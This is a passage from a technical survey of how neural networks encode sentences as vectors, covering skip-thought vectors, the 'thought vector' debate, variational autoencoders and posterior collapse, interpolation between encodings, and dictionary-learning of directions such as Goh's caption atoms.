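| Attention, trained on up to 30 words | 21.50 | 31.44 |
| Single vector, trained on up to 50 words | 17.82 | 26.71 |
| Attention, trained on up to 50 words | 26.75 | 34.16 |
| The same, trained for longer | 28.45 | 36.15 |
| Phrase-based system | 33.30 | 35.63 |

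The attention network trained on the shorter sentences beat the single-vector network trained on the longer ones. The attention network trained on sentences of up to 50 words showed no decline even on sentences of 50 words or more. In one test sentence, a doctor may admit patients to a hospital "based on his status as a health care worker". The single-vector network translated this phrase into French that meant "based on his state of health", while the attention network translated it correctly.

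One of Sutskever's reversed networks reached 30.59 with a single vector, a higher score than attention had yet achieved. But that network was much larger and had a French vocabulary of 80,000 words instead of 30,000. The table gives a fairer comparison because both designs used the same data and training procedure, and attention scored much higher there.

After translation research adopted attention, a twenty-word sentence had twenty vectors, or 40,000 numbers, and a longer one had more. This mattered for anyone who hoped to read the encodings, because no single point represented a sentence any longer, and there was no obvious straight line between two sentences of different lengths. Researchers who wanted a single vector had to build networks for that purpose.

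### Writing phrases from meaning vectors

Some researchers were already trying to generate text from vectors that came from the study of word meaning rather than translation. In *How to make words with vectors*, Dinu and Baroni (2014) posed the general problem of finding the phrase that best expresses the meaning a vector represents.

Their vectors were distributional, which means that each one summarises the contexts in which a word occurs, here in 2.8 billion words of text. A phrase can have such a vector too. If we treat "red car" as one long word, we can compute a vector from the places where it occurs, without looking at the vectors for "red" and "car". Dinu and Baroni called this an observed vector. They also built composed vectors from the two words,

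p = W[u, v]

where u and v are word vectors of 300 numbers each, [u, v] is the two joined together, and W is a table of weights that brings the result back to 300 numbers.

To generate a phrase from p, they reversed this process. A second table of weights, W′, splits p into two vectors, and a search returns the adjective closest to one and the noun closest to the other. They fitted W′ by least squares on the 50,000 most frequent phrases of each type and tested it on 200 others. The search covered 20,000 adjectives and 20,000 nouns, or 400 million possible phrases.

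The method recovered every adjective and every noun from composed vectors. This is a modest result, because choosing one adjective and one noun takes fewer than 29 bits, and both words had gone into the vector. Observed vectors are a harder test because they were not built from the two words. The method found the right adjective for 36 per cent of them and the right noun for 61 per cent.

The errors are more interesting than the scores. "Hard case" came back as "difficult case" and "stereo speakers" as "omni-directional sound", whereas the wrong words from the sequential RAAM of Blank and colleagues had mostly kept only the grammatical class. We should expect errors that keep the meaning if a vector represents meaning. The method has no language model to make its output plausible, so it sometimes produces clumsy phrases like "religious religion". But the choice of words comes from the vector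 to a degree that is hard to guarantee with a trained decoder, although the experimenters supplied the grammatical structure.

The method worked poorly on longer phrases. Dinu and Baroni took phrases like "pre-war days" and split them repeatedly to get a noun, a preposition and another noun. The first noun was right 98 per cent of the time, the preposition 8 per cent and the second noun 13 per cent. Some of the misses were reasonable paraphrases, such as "years during 1930s" for "inter-war years". But "pre-war days" became "days after wartime", which keeps the topic but reverses the meaning. In another test, they composed phrases in English and generated them in Italian, getting both words right in 21 per cent of cases.

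### Stories from skip-thought vectors

A year later, Kiros, Zhu and colleagues (2015), in *Skip-Thought Vectors*, trained an encoder for whole sentences without any translations. They used 74 million sentences from 11,038 unpublished novels. The encoder turns one sentence into a vector, and two decoders use that vector to predict the sentence before it and the sentence after it. Training raises the sum of the log-probabilities of both neighbours:

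Σₜ log P(wₜ of the next sentence | earlier words, h) + Σₜ log P(wₜ of the previous sentence | earlier words, h)

where h is the encoding. Sentences that could appear in the same place in a story should then get similar vectors. The main versions had 2,400 numbers, and a combination of two had 4,800.

The decoder for the next sentence is a language model, so it can also generate a story. Kiros and colleagues encoded a sentence, generated the next one, added it to the text and repeated the process for twenty sentences. The result opens with someone grabbing the narrator's hand, mentions trembling chins and sweaty fingertips, and ends with a question about stealing a baby's prints. They said it reads like a novel, "albeit a nonsensical one".

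We can learn little about the vectors from this passage. The decoder was trained on thousands of romance and fantasy novels, and would probably produce text in this style whatever vector it received. There is also no single correct next sentence to compare the output with, whereas a reconstruction can be compared with the original. A more useful experiment would have been to replace each vector with one from another book and check whether the story changed.

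*Rethinking Skip-thought* (2017) describes an experiment in which the network was also trained to reconstruct its own input, and the vectors then did worse on the evaluation tasks. What helps a network predict a sentence's neighbours seems to conflict, at least a little, with what helps it repeat the sentence word for word.

### "Thought vectors" and an objection

Geoffrey Hinton suggested the name "skip-thoughts", and he did more than anyone to spread the idea that these vectors represent thoughts. Dinu and Baroni had already written about turning strings of words into vector "thoughts", and about one day turning recordings of brain activity into words.

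In a Reddit question-and-answer session in November 2014, covered in KDnuggets' *Geoff Hinton AMA* (2014), Hinton wrote that recurrent networks now offered a lot more hope for understanding language than they once had, and he pointed to the translation work of Sutskever and of the Montreal group. In May 2015, Android Authority (2015) relayed his forecast to the *Guardian* that "thought vectors" could give machines something like human common sense within a decade. BigDATAwire's *Can Thought Vectors Deliver Human-Level Reasoning?* (2019) quotes his 2015 speech to the Royal Society, in which he spoke of a vector that "captures the meaning of the sentence".

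LeCun and colleagues give the scholarly version of the idea in their *Nature* review. They describe how an English encoder can learn a final state that is a good representation of "the thought expressed by the sentence". They call this state a thought vector, and the French decoder starts from it. This naive method had quickly become competitive with the best translation systems, which they thought raised serious doubts about whether understanding a sentence requires internal symbolic expressions and rules of inference. They thought its success better fit the view that everyday reasoning involves many simultaneous analogies.

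This is the old dispute with Fodor and Pylyshyn, and the translation results don't settle it. Success at translation shows that a network can do without symbols written in by a programmer, but the network could still have learned symbols of its own, because a vector can contain a list of them. Balogh had found something close to such a list in Chalmers's encodings. By the time the review appeared, attention had also weakened translation as an example, and LeCun and colleagues expected language systems to become much better once they learned to attend to one part of a text at a time.

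The best-known objection came from Raymond Mooney, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin. In June 2014 he gave an invited talk at a workshop on semantic parsing, the task of turning sentences into logical formulas. You can't, he told the audience, cram the meaning of a whole sentence into a single vector. (He put two expletives in it.)

This claim is wrong if it is about capacity, since a vector can store every word of a sentence. It is more convincing if it is about storing meaning in a usable form, including who did what to whom and whether it happened at all. A logical formula represents these things explicitly, and a method that compares vectors needs access to them too.

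Kiros and colleagues trained a linear model to predict, from the skip-thought vectors of two sentences, how related people would rate them on a scale from 1 to 5. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.858 with the human ratings, slightly better than those of an LSTM trained for the task, but some were wrong. The table paraphrases four of the test pairs.

| One sentence | The other sentence | People | Model |
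|---|---|---|---|
| A man drives a car | The same, in the passive | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Someone performs acrobatics on a motorcycle | The same, with "tricks" for "acrobatics" | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Someone performs tricks on a motorcycle | A performer tricks someone on a motorcycle | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| Someone pours ingredients into a pot | The same, with "nobody" for "someone" | 3.5 | 4.2 |

The model handled the change from active to passive well, but this doesn't prove that the two vectors are close, because it had trained on 4,500 rated pairs and could have learned to ignore any part of the vector that records voice. The motorcycle sentences fit the idea of a thought vector less well. The model gave 4.4 both to a fair paraphrase and to a sentence about somebody being tricked, which has many of the same words but describes a different event. A more elaborate model might have separated them, since the vectors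 may still contain the difference in a form that a linear model can't use.

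## 2015 to 2016: Decoding the points between two sentences

An encoder produces only certain vectors, but a decoder will write something from any vector of the right length. Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, took advantage of this to explore the space between sentences. They decoded points on the straight line

z(t) = (1 − t)z₁ + tz₂

between the encodings z₁ and z₂ of two sentences. Bowman and colleagues did the work at Google and first released it in November 2015. They used greedy decoding, so any change in the text along the line comes from the change in the vector.

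### A path through a plain autoencoder

They first tried an ordinary autoencoder, decoding points on the line between its encodings of "i went to the store to buy some groceries" and "horses are my favorite animal". The sentences in the middle, such as "i were to buy any groceries", were not grammatical English. A later one, "horses are to buy any animal", combines "to buy" from the first sentence with "horses are" and "animal" from the second.

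The way an autoencoder learns makes this unsurprising. Training lowers the total

−Σ log p(x | enc(x))

over the training sentences x, where enc(x) is the encoding of x. The decoder only ever receives vectors that the encoder has computed from real sentences. A point halfway between two of them adds nothing to the total, so training never corrects what the decoder writes there. The encoder can also place the sentences anywhere, as long as the decoder can tell them apart.

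Real sentences leave most of the space empty. Labeling just 27 of the numbers in a vector as high or low gives 2²⁷ combinations, or about 134 million, which is more than the 80 million sentences in the largest corpus that Bowman and colleagues used.

The decoder's probabilities change smoothly along the line, but greedy decoding shows only the most probable word at each step. The text changes when a different word becomes the most probable, and "horses" can replace "i" well before "animal" replaces "groceries". A decoder that had learned a lot of grammar might still write a sensible sentence between those two changes. But the decoder of a plain autoencoder can get nearly every word from the vector, so it probably has less need to learn grammar.

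### Giving each sentence a region

To fill the gaps, Bowman and colleagues turned to the variational autoencoder, or VAE, which Kingma and Welling (2013) had introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*. For each sentence, the encoder of a VAE computes a list of means μ and a list of standard deviations σ. The decoder receives

z = μ + σε

where ε is random noise, drawn afresh for each number from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The same sentence gives a different z each time, so the decoder has to learn to write it from a whole region of the space.

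The training objective comes from a simple picture of how text arises. First, z comes from a fixed distribution p(z), called the prior, which is usually the standard normal distribution for every number. Then the decoder writes a sentence x with probability p(x | z). A good model should give real sentences a high overall probability p(x), but computing p(x) means averaging over every possible z, which is impractical. Bayes' rule offers a way round this. For any z,

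p(x) = p(x | z) p(z) / p(z | x)

where p(z | x), the true posterior, describes which vectors could have led to x. Let q(z | x) be the encoder's distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If we take logarithms, add and subtract log q(z | x), and average over vectors drawn from q, we get

log p(x) = E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)) + KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z | x))

Here E stands for the average over q, and KL(q ‖ p) = E[log q(z) − log p(z)] is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It measures how far q is from p, and it is zero if they are the same and positive otherwise. We can't compute the last term, because we don't know the true posterior. But it can't be negative, so dropping it leaves a lower bound:

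log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

Training a VAE means raising the right-hand side. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises any distribution that differs from the prior, and Kingma and Welling give a formula for it when both distributions are normal:

KL = ½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − 1 − log σⱼ²)

A number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 adds nothing to the penalty. Moving its mean to 2 adds 2, and narrowing its standard deviation to 0.1 adds about 1.8. As the standard deviation approaches zero, the penalty grows without limit.

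The two terms conflict. With reconstruction alone, the encoder would shrink every region almost to a point, making the model effectively a plain autoencoder. *Natural Language Generation with Neural Variational Models* (2018) describes this happening when the KL term had a weight of only 0.001. In those experiments, the networks that reconstructed sentences best generally generated worse ones from random vectors. If the KL term were used alone, every sentence would have the same region, and the vector would contain no information about which sentence it came from. Together, the terms should produce regions that are distinct enough to decode but wide enough to cover the parts of the space where the prior puts most of its probability.

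### When the decoder ignores the vector

Bowman and colleagues used single-layer LSTMs for both the encoder and the decoder. In nearly every run, training drove the KL term to zero. The encoder gave every sentence the same distribution, the prior, so z carried no information about the sentence and the decoder became an ordinary language model. This failure is now called posterior collapse, which *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* (2019) defines as q(z | x) = p(z | x) = p(z) for every sentence x.

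Early image VAEs had largely avoided this because their decoders predicted each pixel separately, so any connection between the pixels had to come through z. A text decoder also receives the previous words, which can already be used to predict a great deal about the next one.

Bowman and colleagues attributed the decoder's neglect of z to how training proceeds. At the start, z is noisy and carries little information about the sentence, and an LSTM is sensitive to small disturbances, so the decoder improves fastest by relying on the previous words. Once it ignores z, the reconstruction term gives the encoder no useful signal, and the KL term keeps the encoder's distribution at the prior.

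Chen, Kingma and colleagues (2016), in *Variational Lossy Autoencoder*, argued that collapse can happen even if training works perfectly. Rearranging the equation for log p(x) shows that the loss, which is the bound with its sign reversed, equals

−log p(x) + KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z | x))

Suppose the decoder can predict text as well as possible without z. Using z then can't lower the first part on average. Ignoring z makes the second part zero, because the encoder's distribution and the true posterior both equal the prior. Using z would usually make the second part positive, because the encoder's simple bell curves rarely match the true posterior exactly. Collapse is then the best solution. No LSTM could predict text that well, so the argument doesn't fully explain what happened in 2015, but it suggests that a better language model is a worse decoder for learning informative encodings.

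In *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017) showed with a small experiment that a VAE can fit its data well even when its encodings hold almost no information about the data. They generated data from a hidden two-way choice that shared 0.5 nats of information with the data (a nat is about 1.44 bits). A standard VAE learned the distribution of the data almost perfectly, but with an average KL of only 0.0002 nats. When they trained the same model to reach a KL of 0.5 nats, it fitted the data just as well, and its encodings separated the two hidden cases.

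### Annealing and word dropout

Bowman and colleagues used two remedies. The first, KL annealing, multiplies the KL term by a weight that starts near zero and gradually rises to 1. Early in training, the encoder can put information into z with almost no penalty, so the decoder can learn to use it. Once the weight reaches 1, the network trains on the true bound.

They plotted one such run on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of newspaper text. The KL reached 7.5 nats at about step 1,500, when the weight was still below 2 per cent. As the penalty took effect, the KL fell by almost nine tenths, to about 0.8 by step 6,000. It then rose slowly to 1.1 by step 18,000, so annealing had prevented a complete collapse.

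The other remedy, word dropout, weakens the decoder. During training, it randomly replaces some of the previous words with the "unknown" symbol, so the decoder has to rely more on z. The keep rate is the share of words left in place. At a keep rate of zero, the decoder gets no information about the previous words and has only z and its position in the sentence.

Annealing isn't reliable by itself. In *Spherical Latent Spaces for Stable Variational Autoencoders*, Xu and Durrett (2018) trained similar networks on the Penn Treebank. Annealing raised the final KL from 3.37 to 6.52 with one LSTM layer, but only from 0.00 to 1.05 with three. The one-layer network had the lower loss, 125 compared with 132, although the larger network could in principle do everything the smaller one does. Xu and Durrett concluded that training had either overfitted or become stuck.

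Their own solution was to place the encodings on the surface of a sphere and fix how widely each one spreads. The KL then depends only on the spread, so it stays constant and training can't drive it to zero. But *λ-VAE* (2026) still describes collapse as a common failure of VAEs, and *Autoregressivity in the Latent Space of a GP-VAE Language Model* (2025) lists KL annealing among the usual remedies.

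### Losses on the Penn Treebank

Bowman and colleagues compared their VAE with a plain recurrent language model, each with and without access to the previous words. For each model, an automatic search chose the settings over 200 runs of ten hours each. They considered only VAEs whose KL was clearly above zero, since a collapsed VAE would just be another language model.

The table shows their test results. The loss is the average of −log p(x) per sentence, in nats. Perplexity expresses the same result per word. A perplexity of 116 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 116 equally likely words.

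| Model | Previous words given: loss | Perplexity | Previous words withheld: loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain language model | 100 | 116 | 135 | over 600 |
| VAE | 101, including KL of 2 | 119 | 125, including KL of 15 | 380 |

With the previous words available, the VAE did slightly worse than the plain language model. The difference may not be real, because the VAE's figure is an upper bound on its true loss. When Xu and Durrett repeated the experiment, the VAE scored 99 and the language model 100. In either case, a vector for the whole sentence barely changed how well the network predicted text.

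When the models were not given the previous words, the vector helped a great deal. The VAE beat the plain language model, which could do little more than guess common words, by 10 nats per sentence.

The KL is part of the VAE's loss, so we can subtract it to see how much z helped with reconstruction. When the decoder was given the previous words, z reduced the reconstruction loss by 1 nat, to 99, with a KL of 2. Without those words, z reduced it by 25 nats, to 110, with a KL of 15. The reduction can exceed the KL because a decoder without the previous words has to predict each word separately, so a single fact about the sentence, such as that it concerns share prices, helps with many words. A decoder given the previous words can infer the topic after the first few.

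### How much information a KL of 2 or 15 allows

The KL also limits how much the vector can say about the sentence. Let q(z) be the average of the encoder's distributions over all sentences. The average KL then splits into two parts, as *Exact Rate-Distortion in Autoencoders via Echo Noise* (2019) sets out:

average of KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)) = I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

I(x; z) is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing z reduces our uncertainty about x. The last term measures how far the encodings as a whole differ from the prior. It can't be negative, so the average KL is an upper bound on the information z carries about x.

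One nat is about 1.44 bits, so a KL of 2 nats means the vector carries at most 2.9 bits per sentence, enough to pick one of about seven equally likely alternatives. This is at most 2 per cent of the 100 nats, or 144 bits, that the plain language model needs to specify an average sentence.

With a KL of 15 nats, z can carry at most 21.6 bits of information about a sentence. Penn Treebank sentences average 21.1 words, and the language model without previous words needs 135 nats for each sentence, or about 9.2 bits per word. At that rate, 21.6 bits would specify just over two words. Bowman and colleagues presented this version of the VAE as a demonstration that z can encode "the full content of sentences", but two words is far less than that. The vector's 111 numbers could have held much more, but the noise and the KL penalty kept the amount of information small.

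Two VAEs can also have the same loss while their encodings hold very different amounts of information. Xu and Durrett's version whose decoder wasn't given the previous words had a loss of 125, the same as Bowman's, but its KL was 6.3 nats instead of 15, which allows at most 9.1 bits per sentence. Their spherical version had a KL of 18.6 nats and a better loss of 117, so encodings could be more informative without making predictions worse.

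### Hiding words from the decoder

For their other experiments, Bowman and colleagues trained their networks on about 80 million sentences from the collection of novels that Kiros and colleagues had used for skip-thought vectors. They varied the keep rate and measured both parts of the loss on 10,000 new sentences. They supplied all the previous words at test time, except to the network trained without any. The table gives the results, with the KL also converted to bits.

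| Words kept in training | Reconstruction loss (nats) | KL (nats) | Total (nats) | Upper limit on information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 45.0 | 0.01 | 45.0 | 0.01 |
| 90% | 40.9 | 4.7 | 45.6 | 6.7 |
| 75% | 37.7 | 8.8 | 46.5 | 12.6 |
| 50% | 33.4 | 15.1 | 48.6 | 21.8 |
| 0% | 34.8 | 20.9 | 55.7 | 30.2 |

The network with the best total loss stored no information in z. Hiding more words from the decoder forced more information into z, but each added nat of KL reduced the reconstruction loss by less than a nat. This fits Chen and colleagues' argument that training on this objective leaves as much as possible to the decoder. Bowman and colleagues did not adjust the other settings for each keep rate, which may explain part of the increase in total loss.

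They also drew random vectors from the prior and decoded them greedily, so any variety in the output came from the vectors. The network that had kept every word in training produced "no," he said from two of the three vectors shown and "thank you," he said from the third. At a keep rate of 75 per cent, the sentences were varied and well formed, including one about a woman following a man to the door. At 50 per cent, grammatical errors appeared, as in "maybe two or two". At zero, one vector gave "i hear some of of of". This last network had the highest KL but produced the worst English, because its decoder could no longer use one word to choose the next.

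The remaining experiments used a single word dropout setting, which the paper reports inconsistently. The text gives a dropout rate of 75 per cent, which would mean keeping a quarter of the words, but the sample captions refer to keeping 75 per cent. The captions are probably right, because the paper shows results for a network that kept 75 per cent of the words but none for one that kept 25 per cent. If so, the encodings in these experiments carried at most about 12.6 bits per sentence. If the network had kept a quarter of the words, we would expect a limit between 22 and 30 bits.

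### Filling in the ends of sentences

Bowman and colleagues next removed the last fifth of each sentence and had the VAE and a plain language model fill it in. Both models wrote from right to left, so they had to produce the missing words before reaching the given ones. The language model used beam search with a beam size of 15. The VAE began with "unknown" symbols in the gap, encoded the sentence, took the most likely z and filled the gap using a beam size of 5. It then encoded the completed sentence and filled the gap again, for three rounds in total, so that the two models used about the same amount of computation.

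The VAE's endings often suited the sentence better. For "she punched the cell", the VAE supplied "phone" and the language model supplied "again". The original ending was "too". For a sentence in which a man got out of a car and "could see", the VAE produced "through the driver's door". The language model produced "it" and then closed the quotation with "i said", although the sentence contained no speech.

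To score the endings, Bowman and colleagues trained classifiers to tell completed sentences from real ones. They defined the adversarial error as a classifier's percentage accuracy minus 50, so a lower score is better, and a classifier that can't tell the two apart, and is therefore right half the time, gives a score of zero.

| Classifier | Plain language model | VAE |
|---|---|---|
| Looks only at which words occur | 28.3 | 22.4 |
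| LSTM that reads the sentence in order | 38.9 | 35.6 |

The LSTM classifier could tell the language model's endings from the originals with about 88.9 per cent accuracy, and the VAE's with about 85.6 per cent. A separate language model gave the two models' sentences almost equal probability, with losses of 46.0 and 46.1. Bowman and colleagues note that this measure favours stock phrases like "he said", which the classifiers easily recognised.

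The test was deliberately hard for the plain language model. The model generated sentences from right to left, so it had no information about the rest of the sentence when it chose the final word, and its beam limited that word to the 15 most probable sentence endings. The result is good evidence that the VAE's decoder used z, because z could give the decoder information about the rest of the sentence before it generated the ending. The result doesn't show that the VAE is the better tool for completing sentences, because a left-to-right language model could have used all the known words.

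### What came back from the encodings

The VAE did not reliably reproduce its input. Bowman and colleagues encoded three sentences, then decoded the mean of each resulting distribution and three random samples from it. The mean for "how are you doing?" decoded to "what are you doing?", and the mean for "i went to the kitchen" decoded to the same sentence. Samples for the kitchen sentence included "i went to my apartment" and "i looked around the room".

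The longest of the three, "we looked out at the setting sun", was decoded from the mean as "they were laughing at the same time". Its samples included "i looked up at the blue sky" and "it was down on the dance floor". The decoded sentences could lose the sun, the looking and the people, but every version had seven words and ended with a preposition, "the" and two more words. Bowman and colleagues concluded that the encodings appeared to record the number of words, their parts of speech and something about the topic.

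This is roughly what we should expect from 12.6 bits, which can distinguish about 6,300 equally likely alternatives. That is enough to specify a sentence pattern and a rough topic, but not seven particular words.

The objective also gives a reason why the encodings would reflect form more than meaning. When the regions of two sentences overlap, the decoder sometimes receives the same vector for both and can't determine which to write. The loss is calculated word by word, so this ambiguity adds little to it if the sentences share many words in the same positions. "I went to the kitchen" and "i went to my apartment" can therefore share a region with only a small increase in loss. Overlap with a paraphrase that used different words in a different order would increase the loss more, even if the paraphrase meant the same thing.

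### Paths through the VAE

For the VAE, Bowman and colleagues again greedily decoded points along lines, this time between random points in the latent space, and the sentences in between were now grammatical. Along one path, "i want to talk to you" first changed from talking to being together, then gained a negation, lost its quotation marks and ended as "she didn't want to be with him". Another went from "he was silent for a long moment" through "it was dark and cold" to "it was my turn".

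Neighbouring sentences often shared a topic or a structure, although the topic could change a lot along a path. One path began with somebody disliking something, passed through several sentences about events thirty years ago, and ended with "come here in five minutes". The sentences on the second path above also got steadily shorter, from seven words to four. The plain autoencoder's sentences went from nine words to five without ever getting longer, so this shortening isn't specific to the VAE.

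Bowman and colleagues thought the contrast with the plain autoencoder supported their view that a VAE learns smooth representations that "fill up" the space. Their evidence was one printed path for the plain autoencoder and several for the VAE, and they described the additional ones in their appendix as selected. They did not count how many sentences were grammatical, measure how much the text changed at each step or ask readers to judge the paths. Later researchers developed ways to measure interpolation.

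The two sets of paths also had different kinds of endpoints. The plain autoencoder's path joined the encodings of two chosen sentences that had little in common, while the VAE's paths joined random points, so their end sentences were whatever the decoder produced there. A closer comparison would have encoded the same pairs of sentences with both networks and checked whether the ends of each path matched the originals. This check matters because a VAE can produce a smooth path between two sentences it has failed to reconstruct.

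Better grammar along the path could come mainly from the decoder. Random noise and the KL penalty make z unreliable for predicting individual words, so a VAE's decoder has to learn to produce plausible text from limited information. It can then do the same at a point between two encodings. The steady changes in topic and sentence pattern are better evidence about the vectors, because a decoder that did not use z would produce the same sentence at every point.

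A straight line between two encodings can also leave the part of the space that training covers, even in a VAE. Suppose z has d numbers, each drawn independently from the standard normal distribution. Its squared length averages d, with a standard deviation of √(2d). The midpoint between two such vectors has an average squared length of only d/2, because independent numbers partly cancel out when averaged. The Penn Treebank VAE whose decoder saw previous words used 13 numbers, so the midpoint's squared length averages 6.5, which is not unusual when the typical range is 13 ± 5. The version without previous words used 111 numbers, so the average is 55.5, far below the typical 111 ± 15. If the encodings fill the prior as intended, the decoder would almost never receive such a short vector in training.

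### Similar form, opposite feeling

Bowman and colleagues thought the codes along these paths "mostly contain syntactic information", such as the number of words and their parts of speech, with some topic information that stayed consistent over short stretches of a path. They also noticed that sentences with opposite feelings could have similar encodings, such as "the pain was unbearable" and "the thought made me smile". These two sentences are next to each other on a path printed in an earlier version of the paper. The path that ends with "she didn't want to be with him" has a similar step, from wanting to be with someone to not wanting to.

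They compared this to word vectors, in which "good" and "bad" are often close together because they occur in similar contexts. The result is awkward for anyone hoping to find thought vectors, because a small movement in this space can reverse what a sentence says while barely changing its structure.

The VAE's encodings were still somewhat more useful than those of a plain autoencoder. In an appendix, Bowman and colleagues trained simple classifiers to sort questions by the type of answer they call for. The classifiers were 87.0 per cent accurate with the VAE's encodings and 84.2 per cent with the plain autoencoder's. But a method that combined word vectors while ignoring their order reached 87.3 per cent, and skip-thought vectors reached 91.4 per cent. Bowman and colleagues suggested that the comparison may be unfair to the VAE, because pushing all the encodings towards a single bell curve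 makes it harder for a simple classifier to separate groups.

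## 2016 to 2018: Splitting encodings into parts and moving along directions

Interpolation moves from one encoding towards another, so each path depends on the two sentences at its ends. A stronger hypothesis is that a direction can have the same meaning everywhere in the latent space. If d is a direction for the past tense, then decoding v + αd, where α sets the step size, should put the sentence encoded by v into the past tense and change nothing else. This is a demanding test if d must also work on sentences that were not used to find it. Changing the vector also tests whether the decoder uses the information.

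### Adding and subtracting averages

Gabriel Goh's *Decoding The Thought Vector* (2016) describes an early example that used pictures. A researcher named White averaged an autoencoder's encodings of several smiling faces and called the result the smile vector. Adding it to the encoding of another face made the decoded face smile. Decoding the smile vector by itself produced a generic, vaguely feminine face with an exaggerated grin. An average of smiling faces contains everything those faces have in common, not just the smile, so it makes sense to subtract the average of a comparison group.

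*neural-storyteller*, a program by Ryan Kiros that writes short romantic stories about photographs, does this with text. Kiros trained a decoder to rebuild passages of romance novels from their skip-thought vectors, the encodings trained to predict neighbouring sentences. For a new photograph, a separate network retrieves suitable captions, 100 by default, and the skip-thought encoder turns them into a vector x. The program then decodes

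F(x) = x − c + b

where c is the average vector of a large set of photo captions and b is the average vector of long romance passages. The intention is to keep the "thought" of the caption while replacing its style. One sample story has a beach, a sunrise over the ocean and a woman in love who has no intention of escaping.

The beach probably came from the vector, but we can learn little about b from the romance, because the decoder was trained only on romance novels. The average of F(x) over all the captions is exactly b, so the shift moves the captions as a group from a region the decoder never trained on to the middle of one it trained on heavily. This move may also be part of why the shift helps.

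Kiros also supplied a version of b averaged from Taylor Swift lyrics, which is a better test because the decoder stays the same. The sample output for a beach photograph is a few short phrases about being alone with someone on the beach and feeling the sea breeze, which a display setting splits into lines at the commas. Kiros reports that the vectors are sensitive to length, punctuation, vocabulary and, loosely, sentence structure, so b changes all of these together. The difference between two averages captures every way the two collections differ, not only style.

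### When vector arithmetic should work

A simple account of how a network might store a sequence explains why addition can work. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, tested the hypothesis that an encoding is a sum with one term for each item in its position:

h = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

Here fᵢ is a vector for the item, rᵢ is a vector for its position, and fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ is the table of products of each number in fᵢ with each number in rᵢ. W and b turn the sum of these tables into a vector of the same length as the encoding. Changing the second number of a sequence from 1 to 5 then changes h by the same amount whatever the other numbers are, because the other terms cancel. So the encoding of 2 1 7, minus that of 3 1 0, plus that of 3 5 0, should equal the encoding of 2 5 7.

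They trained small encoder–decoder networks to copy or reverse sequences of six numbers. In 99.2 per cent of such sums of three encodings, the nearest encoding was the correct one. Unlike earlier tests on word vectors, theirs did not exclude the three original encodings from the search. They also fitted the formula to each network and gave the decoder the formula's vector in place of the real encoding. The decoder still produced the right output 99.97 per cent of the time, so the formula captures nearly everything the decoder uses.

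In 1994, Phillips had to build this kind of multiplication into his network by hand, whereas these networks learned something equivalent from training. But the result covers only swapping up to three items in fixed-length sequences. Zhang and McCoy's tests on English used a single template, "the … will … the …", and a direction that replaces "chef" with "linguist" is very different from one that changes style.

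### A vector as a sum of atoms

Goh took the idea of meaningful directions to its logical conclusion. Perhaps the whole vector is a sum of them:

v ≈ x₁a₁ + x₂a₂ + … + xₘaₘ

The directions a₁, …, aₘ are called atoms, and they form a dictionary, which can contain many more atoms than v has numbers. Nearly all the weights x₁, …, xₘ are zero. Goh compared the atoms to tags such as "sunglasses" or "blonde", since any one picture has only a few tags. On this view, the individual numbers in v have no meaning by themselves.

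It may seem impossible to recover the atoms from their sum, since 7 could be 3 + 4 or 2 + 5. But a vector can reveal its parts if there are few of them and they point in sufficiently different directions. Take vectors of four numbers and a dictionary of eight atoms:

a₁ = (1, 0, 0, 0), a₂ = (0, 1, 0, 0), a₃ = (0, 0, 1, 0), a₄ = (0, 0, 0, 1)

b₁ = ½(1, 1, 1, 1), b₂ = ½(1, −1, 1, −1), b₃ = ½(1, 1, −1, −1), b₄ = ½(1, −1, −1, 1)

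Suppose v = 4a₂ + 2b₃ = (1, 5, −1, −1), and we know only v and the dictionary. Orthogonal matching pursuit, the method Goh used, first takes the dot product of v with every atom. This is 5 for a₂, 4 for b₃ and at most 2 in absolute value for the others, so the method picks a₂. Subtracting 5a₂ leaves (1, 0, −1, −1). The best match for this remainder is b₃, with a dot product of 1.5. The method then refits the weights of both atoms together, which gives exactly 4 and 2 and leaves no remainder. No weighted sum of any other pair of atoms equals v.

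Recovery can also fail. The vector (1, 0, 1, 0) equals a₁ + a₃, but it also equals b₁ + b₂, and no method can tell which pair produced it. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *DB-KSVD*, give a standard condition that rules this out. If every atom has length 1 and μ is the largest dot product, ignoring sign, between any two of them, recovery is guaranteed for sums of k atoms when

k < ½(1 + 1/μ)

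In the example μ is ½, so the guarantee covers only single atoms. In vectors with more dimensions, many more atoms can be nearly at right angles to one another, which makes μ smaller.

We have to learn the dictionary from a large set of encodings. Goh used K-SVD, an algorithm from 2006 that alternates between two steps until the fit stops improving. It first holds the dictionary fixed and finds a few atoms for each encoding, as above. Then it improves the atoms one at a time. For each atom, it takes the encodings that use it, subtracts the contributions of all the other atoms, and replaces the atom with the direction that best fits what remains.

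K-SVD returns a dictionary for any set of vectors, so finding atoms doesn't by itself show that the network built its encodings from them. Evidence for that has to come from what the atoms do.

### Goh's captions

Goh applied the method to two networks. One was a variational autoencoder for photographs of faces, whose atoms included ones for head angle, lighting, facial hair and expression. The other was NeuralTalk2, a captioning system in which an image network turns a photograph into a vector and a recurrent decoder writes a sentence from it. The decoder resembles those of the translation networks, but the vector encodes a picture. We can therefore use its atoms to study how the decoder responds to parts of a vector, but not how an encoder arranges sentences.

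Goh interpreted each atom by looking at the photographs whose vectors contained it and the sentences the decoder generated from it. One photograph shows a woman holding a dog in a kitchen. He labelled the atoms in its vector "dog", "holding a cat", "girl/woman and cake" and "woman at counter", and the decoder's caption was "a woman is holding a cat in a kitchen". Goh called the caption an excellent synthesis of the parts, but it has the wrong animal, even though one of the atoms was labelled "dog".

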